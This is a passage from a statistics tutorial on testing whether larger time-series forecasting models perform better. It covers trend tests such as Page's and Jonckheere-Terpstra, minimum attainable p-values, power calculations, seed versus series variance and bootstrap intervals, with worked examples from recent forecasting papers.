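The safest remedy Romano and Wolf describe is to require every step to be significant by its own one-sided test. This needs no correction for multiple tests, just as the claim that a model beats every rival needs none, and the false positive rate in their simulations stayed at or below 5%. But the test loses power as the number of steps grows. If every true step is two standard errors and the estimates are independent, the chance that all steps are significant is 41% with two steps and only 1% with ten.

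An older test by Frank Wolak reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that losses never rise with size, so rejecting it is evidence against a steady improvement. Failing to reject it may mean only that the data are too noisy or that there is no trend.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Jonckheere-Terpstra | All groups have the same distribution | An overall tendency in the predicted direction |
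| Patton and Timmermann | No step is an improvement | An improvement at every step, if mixed patterns are impossible |
| Romano and Wolf | At least one step is not an improvement | An improvement at every step |
| Wolak | No step makes accuracy worse | At least one step makes accuracy worse |

*A Robust Test for Monotonicity in Asset Returns* (Taufemback, Troster and Shahbaz, 2022) introduces a new test because existing tests produced too many false positives or had little power when extreme values were common. *Multiple testing of a function's monotonicity* (2026) tests many points on a curve separately and controls the family-wise error rate over all of them, so it can show where the curve rises.

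### Isotonic regression and straight lines

Isotonic regression finds the sequence that fits the data most closely without ever moving in the wrong direction. If three equally large groups have average losses of 0.88, 0.82 and 0.86, the last two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0.88, 0.84 and 0.84. A test then measures how much better this sequence fits than a single overall average. Here the sequence accounts for 57% of the squared variation between the groups, even though the medium models have the lowest loss. The null hypothesis is again that the groups are equal, so a significant result does not establish that the true relation is monotonic.

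In *Testing for Trends in Online Experiments*, Haulk, Richardson and Soriano (2026) compared an isotonic test with a straight-line fit. They used YouTube experiments in which both groups of users had received the same treatment, and added artificial trends to the daily difference between the groups. The straight-line test checked whether the slope was positive. Because results on different days are correlated, they estimated the slope's standard error by leaving out one block of users at a time. For the isotonic test, they resampled blocks of users.

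| Added trend | Straight-line test | Isotonic test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Straight | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| Curved | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| Strongly curved | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| Single jump halfway | 85.1% | 85.9% |

The isotonic test had at most a four-point advantage. The straight-line test detected the single jump almost as often as the isotonic test, so a significant slope does not show that the relation is straight or even gradual. The simulation included no trends that rise and then fall, and results from experiments with very many users may not hold for either test on nine models.

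Fitting a straight line also estimates the size of the trend, which *J* does not. For the nine models above, a line fitted to loss against the logarithm of size falls by 0.040 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.073. The interval assumes independent models with equal scatter around a straight line, and nine points are too few to check these assumptions well.

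## Testing whether larger models forecast better

The Jonckheere-Terpstra test requires independent groups, but researchers usually score every model size on the same series. In the six-series example, Small, Medium and Large have 18 losses, which form 108 pairs from different model sizes. Of these pairs, 66.5 are in the predicted order, against 54 expected by chance, and running the test anyway gives a one-sided p-value of 0.16. Ninety of the pairs compare losses on different series, such as Large on hospital admissions with Small on bus passengers, so differences in difficulty between series hide most of the effect of size.

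### Page's test

Ellis Page published a trend test for matched data in 1963. It ranks the sizes within each series, as the Friedman test does, and checks whether the ranks follow a predicted order. With $k$ sizes and $N$ series, number the sizes from the one predicted to be best ($j=1$, here the largest) to the one predicted to be worst ($j=k$). Write $R_j$ for the sum of size $j$'s ranks over all series, where rank 1 is the lowest loss. Then

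$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{k} j\,R_j,\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{Nk(k+1)^2}{4},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{Nk^2(k+1)^2(k-1)}{144}.$$

The mean and variance of *L* apply under the null hypothesis that every ranking of the model sizes is equally likely on each series. *L* is largest when the largest rank sums have the largest weights, which happens when the sizes rank in the predicted order.

| Series | Large (*j* = 1) | Medium (*j* = 2) | Small (*j* = 3) |
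|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bus passengers | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hospital admissions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Regional electricity load | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Supermarket sales | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Web traffic | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Here *L* is 1 × 8 + 2 × 12 + 3 × 16 = 80. The mean is 72 and the variance is 12, so *z* = 8/3.46 = 2.31 and the one-sided p-value is 0.010. The exact p-value is 0.013, because 611 of the 6⁶ = 46,656 possible sets of rankings give an *L* of 80 or more. The Friedman test, which ignores the predicted order, gives a p-value of about 0.07 on the same ranks.

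With five sizes and ten series, *L* has a mean of 450 and a standard deviation of 15.8 under the null hypothesis, and its maximum is 550. Suppose the rank sums from largest to smallest model are 18, 24, 29, 37 and 42. Then *L* is 511, *z* is 3.86 and the p-value is below 0.0001. The average rank correlation between the predicted and the observed order is (*L* − 450)/100, or 0.61 in this example. The test is significant at the 5% level from *L* = 477, an average correlation of only 0.27, so a significant result does not mean that most series show the predicted order.

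Page's test can also give a significant result when two neighbouring sizes are in the wrong order. With three sizes, *L* depends only on the difference between the rank sums of the smallest and largest models. If Medium is best, Large second and Small last on all ten series of a benchmark, *L* is 130 against a null mean of 120, and the p-value is 0.013. As with the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, a claim of improvement at every step requires testing each step separately.

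Each series should count only once, as in the paired z-test, so a researcher with several horizons per series should average each series' scaled losses across horizons before ranking.

### Series show an order among checkpoints

The p-value of 0.013 is evidence that these three checkpoints tend to rank by size on series of this kind. It does not show that size causes the ranking, because the same three checkpoints were used for all six series.

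Suppose that size has no effect, but each training run ends up slightly better or worse by luck. With enough series, Page's test will detect whatever order the luck produced. The Large checkpoint is as likely to come out ahead of Small as behind it, so a one-sided test will give a significant result in favor of larger models in almost half of such studies. Adding series brings the false positive rate closer to one half, and a stricter significance level only increases the number of series needed to reach a given rate.

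The independent unit for a claim about size is therefore the training run. In the four-series table at the start, the average losses over two seeds fall as size grows, but the losses for each seed alone do not fall consistently (0.86, 0.88 and 0.81 for seed 1, and 0.88, 0.84 and 0.87 for seed 2). With several runs at each size, the researcher can average each run's loss over all series and apply the Jonckheere-Terpstra test to the averages. For these six runs, the test gave a p-value of about 0.16.

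Repeated runs with one architecture and one training recipe show that larger models forecast better in that setup. To claim this about forecasting models in general, researchers need to test several model families, each trained at several sizes.

### One run per size

Developers of large models usually train each size only once. If size has no effect, all *k*! orders of the *k* results are equally likely, so the probability of a perfect order, in which every larger model forecasts better, is 1/*k*!. That is 1/6 (0.17) for three sizes, 1/24 (0.042) for four and 1/120 (0.008) for five. Results from three single runs therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level, and results from four can be only if the order is perfect and the test is one-sided. With five sizes, a one-sided test still gives a p-value of 5/120 (0.042) if one pair of neighbours is swapped. Training each of three sizes twice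 would lower the probability that both runs of every larger size beat both runs of the smaller sizes to 1/90, compared with 1/6 for a perfect order from single runs.

Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, make the most ambitious claim that larger models forecast time series better. They trained five foundation models with 4 million, 22 million, 313 million, 1 billion and 2.5 billion parameters at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. On BOOM, Datadog's own benchmark of monitoring data, the models' mean rank by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) among all the models compared improved with each increase in size, from 7.17 to 5.53, 4.26, 3.96 and 3.88. Mean rank also improved with each increase in size on GIFT-Eval. On TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks from 50 recently collected datasets, the 313-million-parameter model ranked ahead of the 1-billion-parameter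 model and had the lowest MASE of all five.

In *FlexCast*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of a model that learns to fill in hidden stretches of a series. The models had 15, 40 and 131.4 million parameters, and their average MSEs over six datasets and four horizons were 0.360, 0.332 and 0.308, respectively. All three had the same training data and number of training steps.

In contrast, *EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent improvement with size. Its models learn to predict an internal representation of the future as well as the future values. The models with 12.7, 23.3 and 91.7 million parameters had a MASE relative to a seasonal naive forecast of 0.7569, 0.7650 and 0.7523, and a relative CRPS of 0.5470, 0.5591 and 0.5514. The largest model was best by MASE and the smallest by CRPS, while the middle one was worst by both.

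The table counts the pairs of sizes in which the larger model did better, which is the Jonckheere-Terpstra statistic with one model per group.

| Family and metric | Pairs in the predicted order | Probability of at least as many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0, CRPS rank on BOOM | 10 of 10 | 1/120 = 0.008 |
| Toto 2.0, CRPS rank on TIME | 9 of 10 | 5/120 = 0.042 |
| Toto 2.0, MASE on TIME | At most 8 of 10 | At least 14/120 = 0.12 |
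| FlexCast, MSE | 3 of 3 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| EIDOS, MASE | 2 of 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| EIDOS, CRPS | 1 of 3 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

These probabilities are not in the papers. Khwaja and colleagues and Shen and colleagues report no trend test, and Zhou and colleagues base their conclusion on the averages. Only Toto 2.0 has a strong result. Its rows all come from the same five training runs, so they are not independent, and multiplying the rows' probabilities would be pseudoreplication.

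A real effect of size would produce FlexCast's perfect order, but that order would also occur in one of six studies if size had no effect. EIDOS cannot show that size is irrelevant, because three single runs are weak evidence for or against an effect. Page's test could at least establish whether these checkpoints rank by size on datasets of this kind, but it needs every size's loss on every dataset. Shen and colleagues publish only averages for their two smaller models. Khwaja and colleagues publish ranks among all competing models, but the test needs ranks among only the five Toto sizes.

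Toto 2.0's two smallest sizes were trained for 400,000 steps on 3.40 trillion data points, and its three largest for 600,500 steps on 5.04 trillion. Khwaja and colleagues explain that the small models had stopped improving by 400,000 steps and the large ones had not. This is a sensible use of computing power, but the step from 22 to 313 million parameters therefore also added 48% more data. The three largest sizes had the same training budget, but their mean ranks on BOOM range only from 4.26 to 3.88. Chance alone would put three models in perfect order by size with probability 1/6, and on TIME their order is not perfect.

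### Estimating a slope

The straight-line fit from the previous section estimates how much a larger model helps, which a trend test does not. As with the tests, the unit of analysis determines what the confidence interval covers.

For matched data, the researcher can fit one line per series and treat the slopes as the sample. The models in the six-series example have 1, 10 and 100 million parameters, so each slope is half the difference between Large and Small. The slopes are −0.035, −0.005, −0.045, +0.025, −0.040 and −0.035, and they average −0.0225 per tenfold increase in size. The 95% interval from Student's t distribution runs from −0.051 to +0.006. Page's test gave a p-value of 0.013 on the same data, but it counts the regional load series only as one bad ranking, while the slopes also reflect how badly Large did on it. The interval applies to other series of the same kind, forecast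 by the same three checkpoints.

To draw conclusions that apply to new training runs, the researcher fits a line to the average loss of each run. For FlexCast, the MSE falls by 0.055 per tenfold increase in model size. Three points and two estimated coefficients leave only one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval, −0.125 to +0.015, includes zero even though the points lie almost on a line.

For Toto 2.0, the same calculation on the BOOM ranks gives an improvement of 1.16 ranks per tenfold increase in size, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.74. A straight line fits these results poorly, because the improvement was 2.3 ranks per tenfold increase between the two smallest models and only 0.2 between the two largest. Part of this flattening occurs because a model near the top of the table has few models left to pass. A slope fitted to losses avoids this problem, and one fitted to the logarithm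 of the loss can be read as a percentage change. Measured this way, FlexCast's MSE falls by 15% per tenfold increase in size, while EIDOS's MASE falls by 1.1% and its CRPS rises by 0.4%.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, estimated a slope from many models at once. They ran 21 released checkpoints on 23 forecasting tasks from 15 datasets, with different input lengths and horizons, and divided each model's MASE by that of a seasonal naive forecast to get a relative error $E$. Write $P$ for the number of parameters in millions, $C$ for the number of past observations the model receives and $h$ for the horizon. Their formula, with natural logarithms, is

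$$\log E = a + \alpha\log h - \gamma\log C - \beta\,\log P\,\log C + q(\log C)^2.$$

Model size appears only in the fourth term, so the slope of log error against log size is $-\beta\log C$. Larger models therefore gain more from longer input. The estimate of β is 0.00185, so with $C = 2{,}048$ past observations, a tenfold increase in size lowers the error by 3.2%.

The 95% interval for β, from 0.00090 to 0.00322, corresponds to a reduction of between 1.6% and 5.5%. Dai and colleagues computed it by resampling the 15 datasets and repeating the whole estimation each time, with the 21 checkpoints held fixed. Because the interval excludes zero, it is evidence that size is related to accuracy for these checkpoints on other datasets. It does not include the variation from other models or new training runs. The study has no trend test, and its formula could not show error rising with size over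 part of the range, because a positive β makes the predicted error fall with size everywhere.

The formula also predicted results for models left out of the estimation. Dai and colleagues removed the five Toto 2.0 models, re-estimated the formula from the other 16, and used it to predict Toto's error at each model size, averaged over five horizons. The predictions were off by 1.09% on average with 2,048 past observations and by 1.50% with 4,096.

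These errors are small partly because the effect of size is small. Under the published coefficients, the error at 2,048 observations falls by about 9% between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters. If Toto's errors followed the formula exactly, the best constant prediction across sizes would miss by only about 3% on average. Without averaging over horizons, the formula's predictions missed by 11.53%, and a version with no size term missed by 11.84%. Across all 21 checkpoints, the version without size was slightly better, with an average error of 9.96% against 10.13%. The intervals for these differences include zero. The formula therefore describes how error tends to change with size on average, but it is of little help in predicting a particular model's error.

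The same study gives a rough idea of how much such averages vary with the random seed used in training. Dai and colleagues trained two small forecasting networks with three seeds each, and average errors over the 23 tasks varied between seeds by about 0.2% for DLinear and 0.5% for PatchTST. The gaps between the smallest and largest EIDOS models are 0.6% by MASE and 0.8% by CRPS. Foundation models may vary by a different amount because they train for longer and on other data, but gaps this small could plausibly reverse if Zhou and colleagues retrained the models.

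### When size changes along with other things

Many comparisons of size use models from different developers, like the nine in the previous section, so the models differ in many ways besides size. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) lists the main differences for three model families. The first version of MOIRAI, released in March 2024, was trained on 27 billion observations. MOIRAI 2.0, released in August 2025, has a different architecture and only 11.4 million parameters, and was trained on 296 billion observations. TimesFM grew to 500 million parameters in December 2024 and shrank to 200 million in September 2025. Newer models tend to have better training data, so if they are also smaller, small size will appear to improve forecasts.

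Fitting one line to models from different families can reverse the trend within each family. Suppose an older family has losses of 0.90 at 100 million parameters and 0.86 at 1 billion, and a newer one has 0.80 at 10 million and 0.76 at 100 million. In both families the loss falls by 0.04 per tenfold increase in size. A line fitted to all four models rises by 0.03 per tenfold increase, because the older models are larger on average and have higher losses.

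*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) includes GIFT-Eval results for five released foundation models with 11 to 300 million parameters. The smallest has a MASE of 0.771 and the largest 0.798, while the best, at 0.728, has 14 million parameters. The larger model did better in only 3.5 of the ten pairs of models, counting a tie as half. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so these results do not show that adding parameters makes forecasts worse.

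Wen and colleagues measured some of these other influences by changing one thing at a time in a standard transformer, the neural network design behind most current foundation models. They trained the model to fill in hidden parts of each series. Hiding blocks of eight neighbouring segments instead of scattered single segments lowered MASE from 0.750 to 0.696. By Dai and colleagues' formula, a gain of that size would take roughly a hundredfold increase in parameters. Quadrupling the input length lowered MASE from 0.721 to 0.696. Enriching the training data also improved forecasts more than enlarging the model did, although the richer collection overlapped with 23 of the 97 test tasks.

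Wen and colleagues also varied size under a single recipe. They trained models of four widths with 20 layers each, and models of four depths at the maximum width. Performance improved consistently with the number of parameters. The two sets share their largest model, so there are seven models in all. If every step in both sets was an improvement and each model was a single run, the probability of this ordering by chance is 1/7 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/252, or 0.004. They repeated the experiment on training data without the overlap with the test data, which matters because larger models might memorise leaked test data better. These results are good evidence that size helps within this recipe.

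Even there, parameter count did not fully determine accuracy. At similar counts, deep and narrow models beat shallow and wide ones. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so a model with 12 layers of width 1,024 is about 7% larger than one with 20 layers of width 768. By this pattern, however, the larger model should forecast worse. Ordering models by parameter count alone therefore mixes the effects of depth and width.

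A researcher with several families can remove the differences between them by giving each family $f$ its own intercept:

$$\log(\text{loss}_{f,s}) = a_f + b\,\log P_{f,s} + \varepsilon_{f,s}.$$

The slope $b$ then depends only on comparisons between sizes $s$ of the same family. In the invented example with the older and newer models, this gives the falling trend instead of the rising one. The equivalent rank test counts correctly ordered pairs within each family and adds the counts. Dai and colleagues' checkpoints include four families with more than one size: five sizes of Toto 2.0, three of the first MOIRAI generation, and two each of Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt. The probability that all four families would be in perfect order by chance is 1/(120 × 6 × 2 × 2), or 1 in 2,880.

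Family intercepts do not remove differences within a family, such as the extra data for Toto's larger models. Giving every size the same number of training steps, as Shen and colleagues did, only partly solves this, because large models may need more steps to reach their best accuracy. In a separate check on one dataset, Shen and colleagues found that models wider or deeper than their largest one forecast no better with the same training budget, so their three sizes stop near the point where accuracy levels off for that budget. Equal budgets show which size is best for a given amount of training, but the order can change when each size is trained until it stops improving and reaches its best accuracy.

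## What few series and few seeds can show

A rank test on three training runs, one per model size, can never show a significant trend at the 5% level, because chance alone puts them in perfect order one time in six. Other rank tests also have a smallest attainable p-value, the lowest they can return with a given number of series or seeds, however clear the result. Even when a benchmark has enough series for a significant result to be possible, the test may have low power, meaning that it is unlikely to detect a true difference that is small compared with the scatter between series.

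A test's lowest possible p-value is easy to confuse with its power. An early draft of *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, noted that a two-sided test on its eight cases cannot give a p-value below 2/256, or 0.0078, and called this a statement of power. The published version corrects the error. The lowest possible p-value depends only on the number of cases, while power also depends on how large a difference the researcher assumes.

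### The smallest attainable p-value

If one model beats another on all *N* series, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives its lowest possible two-sided p-value, 2/2<sup>*N*</sup>. Under the null hypothesis, all 2<sup>*N*</sup> patterns of wins and losses are equally likely, and one model wins every series in two of them.

When the runs of each model differ only in their seeds, comparing two models usually requires a test for independent groups, such as the rank-sum (Mann-Whitney) test. With *S* runs of each model on one dataset, the test's lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to split the 2*S* results into two equal groups. With three runs of each model, there are 20 ways to do this, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10.

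The table also gives the largest number of tests for which such a p-value passes Holm's first threshold, which is 0.05 divided by that number.

| Series, or seeds per model | Wilcoxon, lowest p-value | Largest family | Rank-sum, lowest p-value | Largest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | none | 0.10 | none |
| 4 | 0.125 | none | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | none | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.0022 | 23 |
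| 7 | 0.016 | 3 | 0.0006 | 85 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 | 0.0002 | 321 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 12 | below 0.0001 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 | below 0.0001 | over 1,000 |
| 11 | 0.0010 | 51 | below 0.0001 | over 1,000 |

For the 36 pairs among nine models, the first threshold is 0.0014, so a benchmark needs at least 11 series to pass it. Comparing one new model with eight rivals requires only nine series. Varshavskiy and colleagues run ten confirmatory tests on nine datasets, which makes their first threshold 0.005. A test can pass it only if one method beats the other on every dataset, because a single loss, even by the smallest margin, raises the p-value to at least 0.0078.

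*GraphNetz* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) compared four neural networks for graph data, such as citation networks, on three datasets with ten seeds each. After Holm's correction, ten of the 18 comparisons were significant by both the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test. The t-test's p-values for these ten ranged from 0.0000007 to 0.0005, while the Wilcoxon p-values were all 0.0117, the lowest possible with ten seeds and six pairs of models per dataset. With five seeds, the lowest possible would have been 0.375. The paper nevertheless recommends the Wilcoxon test as the default for small samples, where it may be unable to find any difference significant.

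The t-test has no minimum p-value, because it assumes that the differentials are normally distributed. Suppose a model's loss is lower by 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 on three series. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.003, while the Wilcoxon test cannot give one below 0.25. The t-test's smaller p-value depends on the assumption of normality, and three values are too few to check it.

A coarse test also has a lower false positive rate than its nominal level. With eight cases, a two-sided sign test at the 5% level rejects only if all eight favor the same model, since seven out of eight gives a p-value of 0.070. Its actual false positive rate is therefore 0.8%.

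Counting related results as independent can make a p-value far too small. *ECHO* (2026), a method for correcting the forecasts of foundation models, lowered the error in all 90 combinations of dataset, foundation model and seed. A sign test on 90 independent wins would give an extremely small p-value, but the combinations use only six datasets, and the lowest p-value a two-sided sign test can give with six datasets is 0.031. Four of the six are hourly and 15-minute records of the same two electricity transformers. If those four count as two units, the lowest possible p-value is 0.125.

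### How many series a difference needs

For a paired test on *N* series, write σ for the standard deviation of the loss differentials across series and δ for the true average difference. The number of series needed is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here α is the significance level and 1 − β is the power. At the 5% level, the observed average is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time, so for 80% power the true average δ must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving 2.80 × σ/√*N* = δ for *N* gives the formula.

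The table gives the number of series for 80% power. The last two columns use the first threshold in Holm's procedure.

| True difference | One test | Family of 8 tests | Family of 36 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| Half a standard deviation | 32 | 52 | 66 |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 126 | 205 | 261 |

These figures treat σ as known. Estimating it from the same data raises the number of series needed from 32 to about 34 and from 66 to about 71. With eleven series, a result can reach significance in a family of 36 tests, but reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes six times as many series.

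In the earlier example with 40 series, B's loss was 1.2% lower than A's, and the differentials had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If 1.2% is the true gain, detecting it with 80% power takes 88 series. With 40, the same test has 80% power only for gains of about 1.8% or more.

Comparing two independent groups of runs takes twice as many runs per model as the formula gives, because both averages are uncertain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that showing a gain of 5 percentage points takes about 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points about 44, and a gain of 2 points about 99. These numbers imply a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. In the formula, σ is the standard deviation between complete training runs, not the fluctuation within one run or the sampling error of one evaluation.

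*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) shows that a test can have enough seeds to reach significance and still miss a difference. With five seeds per method, its rank-sum tests could have given p-values as low as 0.0079, but they found no significant difference in one noisy environment. To estimate power, the study drew new sets of runs at random from the five observed ones, multiplied the baseline's errors by 1.5 and repeated the test 4,000 times. The test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. When the study ran 15 seeds, its method beat every baseline with p < 0.002. The power estimates are probably somewhat too high, because five runs rarely include the extremes that new training runs would produce.

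### More series or more seeds

A benchmark with a fixed budget can add series or training runs. Suppose a researcher trains the models separately on each of *N* series with *S* seeds and averages the differentials. Write $\sigma^2_{\text{series}}$ for the variance of the true differential from one series to another and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ for its variance between seeds on the same series. The variance of the overall average is

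$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{series}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{N S}.$$

Adding seeds reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from the seeds, while adding series also reduces the part that comes from differences between series. If the standard deviation is 2% between series and 1% between seeds, 10 series with 3 seeds each give a standard error of √(4/10 + 1/30) = 0.66%. Using 30 seeds per series lowers it only to 0.64%, and no number of seeds can bring it below 0.63%. Using 30 series with 3 seeds each lowers it to 0.38%, and takes 90 runs of each model instead of the 300 needed for 10 series with 30 seeds.

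The formula assumes that the effect of the training seed is independent from one series to the next. In the running example, and for foundation models, a single checkpoint forecasts every series, so a lucky seed can improve the forecasts for all of them. If the whole seed effect is shared, the second term becomes $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}/S$ and adding series no longer reduces it. The table compares the independent and fully shared cases.

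| Series | Seeds | Standard error, separate training per series | Standard error, seed effect shared by all series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.66% | 0.86% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.64% | 0.66% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.38% | 0.68% |
| 30 | 30 | 0.37% | 0.41% |

If a seed shifts the differential on every series by the same amount, three seeds would leave a standard error of 0.58% even with a million series. A paired test across series cannot detect this uncertainty, because a shared shift does not change the scatter of the differentials. The uncertainty matters for claims about an architecture, but not for claims about particular checkpoints.

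Variation between seeds is also the main source of error when the claim concerns a single dataset. Variation between series is then irrelevant, and the standard error is the standard deviation between seeds divided by √*S*. The same is true of two very similar models, such as a network with and without one extra layer, because the true difference between them hardly varies from series to series. If the standard deviation between series is 0.2% instead of 2%, going from three to 30 seeds on ten separately trained series cuts the standard error from 0.19% to 0.09%.

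### What studies find about seeds

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of randomness on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. They changed one source at a time and trained 200 times for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting parameters generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Repeating the search for good training settings, which few papers do, caused on average as much variance as changing the starting parameters. The total variance was of the same order as the improvements that successive papers had reported on these tasks. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many sources as possible, because changing only the starting parameters understates the uncertainty.

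The effect of the seed on forecast error depends heavily on the dataset and the horizon. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) trains one model with five seeds. On ETTh1, a small dataset of hourly electricity transformer records, the standard deviation of the MSE is 0.004 at 96 steps and 0.013 at 720 steps. On the Weather dataset, it is at most 0.001 at every horizon.

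*OrangeTree* (2026), which combines linear models with decision trees, reports an average MSE of 0.432 on ETTh1 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The best competing model has an MSE of 0.438. Even if that figure were exact, the gap would be only 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.17). On Weather, the gap is 0.008 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so retraining is very unlikely to reverse the order.

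*DMSC* has a similar weakness because its paired t-tests use only five seeds per dataset and horizon. Its main table gives an MSE of 0.462 on ETTh1 at 720 steps, against 0.461 for the best rival, but the model's average in the five-seed experiment is 0.476, with a standard deviation of 0.021. A Wilcoxon test on five seeds could not have found a significant difference in any of the paper's 128 comparisons, so the reported significance relies on the t-test's assumption of normality. Pairing the runs by seed adds little, because two models' runs with the same seed number have no more in common than any other two runs unless the models share something, such as a sample of training data.

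Large differences between models usually persist after retraining. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) retrained five architectures with three seeds, repeating the search for training settings each time. In all 12 combinations of four datasets and three measures, the same model came first with every seed. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* attributes 99.90% of the variance in its results to the architecture and 0.01% to the seed, and concludes that three seeds are enough. The 99.90% reflects the gaps among all nine architectures, including the worst, so it is weak evidence about the difference between two close leaders. If seeds matter so little, adding more would hardly improve precision, but three seeds cannot make up for testing only 12 financial instruments.

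Outside forecasting, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) evaluated a fine-tuned language model on one benchmark of 1,000 questions, which implies a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points. Retraining the model with only the seed changed produced about twice as much variation.

Foundation models are usually too expensive to train repeatedly. *TinyCast* (2026), which introduces a small forecasting model, reports that three training runs of its final recipe differed by up to 0.0009 on its main MASE-based score. Two of the runs differed by only 0.0002, so that pair alone would have understated the spread. The paper's other comparisons rely on single runs, so a gain of less than 0.0009 from a change in the recipe could be due to the seed.

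### Resampling datasets, then seeds

Recent designs use a two-level bootstrap to capture variation across both datasets and seeds in one confidence interval. To compare two methods, Varshavskiy and colleagues resample their nine datasets with replacement, then resample the ten seeds within each drawn dataset, and average the paired differences. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Some of the methods train only once per dataset, so their ten seeds vary only the random sampling from a fixed model.

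Other papers resample fewer levels. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026), whose method needs no training, averages over sampling seeds and then resamples datasets, series and forecast origins. It warns that an interval computed from nested averages does not apply to a headline score that weights the data differently. *Hopformer* (2026) averages over training seeds and resamples blocks of neighbouring forecast origins. It reports the standard deviations across origins and across seeds separately, and notes that variation across training seeds does not measure uncertainty about new datasets. Wen and colleagues resample their benchmark in clusters that keep all horizons of a dataset together. Each of their large models comes from a single training run, so their intervals account for variation across datasets but not across training runs.

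The way a researcher draws seeds has to match the way the models were trained. If each series has its own model, the researcher can draw seeds separately within each series. If one checkpoint forecasts every series, the researcher should draw one set of seeds per repetition and use it for all the series drawn.

In the four-series example from the first section, the second scheme gives Large minus Small a bootstrap standard error of 0.031 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to +0.03. A t-interval from the four series averages alone is much wider, from −0.13 to +0.07, even though the bootstrap interval is meant to cover new seeds as well as new series. Resampling *n* units shrinks the estimated variance of their average to (*n* − 1)/*n* of its proper value, which is 3/4 for four series and 1/2 for two seeds. The percentile method also makes no allowance for having so few units.

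Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured this error by simulation. They compared two classifiers with the same average AUROC (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of two classes). When differences between training runs dominated, a nominal 95% interval from a two-level bootstrap contained the true difference only 83.5% of the time with two runs per method. With five to eight runs, coverage rose to 94–95%. Resampling only the test items gave about 53% coverage regardless of the number of runs. When variation between items dominated, the two-level bootstrap was too cautious, with 98–100% coverage, because it counted some of that variation more than once.

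### Reading a non-significant result

With few series, most comparisons of similar models will be non-significant, and papers often report such results as ties. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) compared Chronos-Bolt with exponential smoothing (ETS) on 36 series, averaging results over eight forecast origins so that each series counted once. On the half with weaker trends, Chronos-Bolt had a MASE of 0.982 against 1.671 for ETS (p = 0.002). On the half with stronger trends, the figures were 1.393 and 1.641 (p = 0.181), which Cherif calls a tie.

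Chronos-Bolt's error was still 15% lower on the strongly trending series. With 18 series, a paired test has 80% power only for differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a gain of that size. A significant result in one half and a non-significant result in the other also don't show that the halves differ. Chronos-Bolt won 78% of the series with weak trends and 44% of those with strong trends. If these are 14 and 8 wins out of 18, an exact test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.086. The proposed rule of choosing a model by trend strength may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the two p-values suggest.

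Calculating a test's power for the observed difference, as some researchers do, does not help interpret a non-significant result, because that power depends only on the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 gives an "observed power" of about 50%, and larger p-values give less. The 40-series example, with a p-value of 0.058, gives 48%. The 27% calculated earlier for the S&P 500 benchmark only restates its test statistic of 1.35. A power calculation done after the test is informative if the assumed difference comes from another source, like the factor of 1.5 in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*.

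A confidence interval is more useful, since it shows which differences the data have not ruled out. An equivalence test turns the interval into a decision. Its null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least a margin *M*, which the researcher sets before the experiment. Donald Schuirmann's two one-sided tests (TOST), published in 1987 for comparing generic drugs with the originals, reject it if

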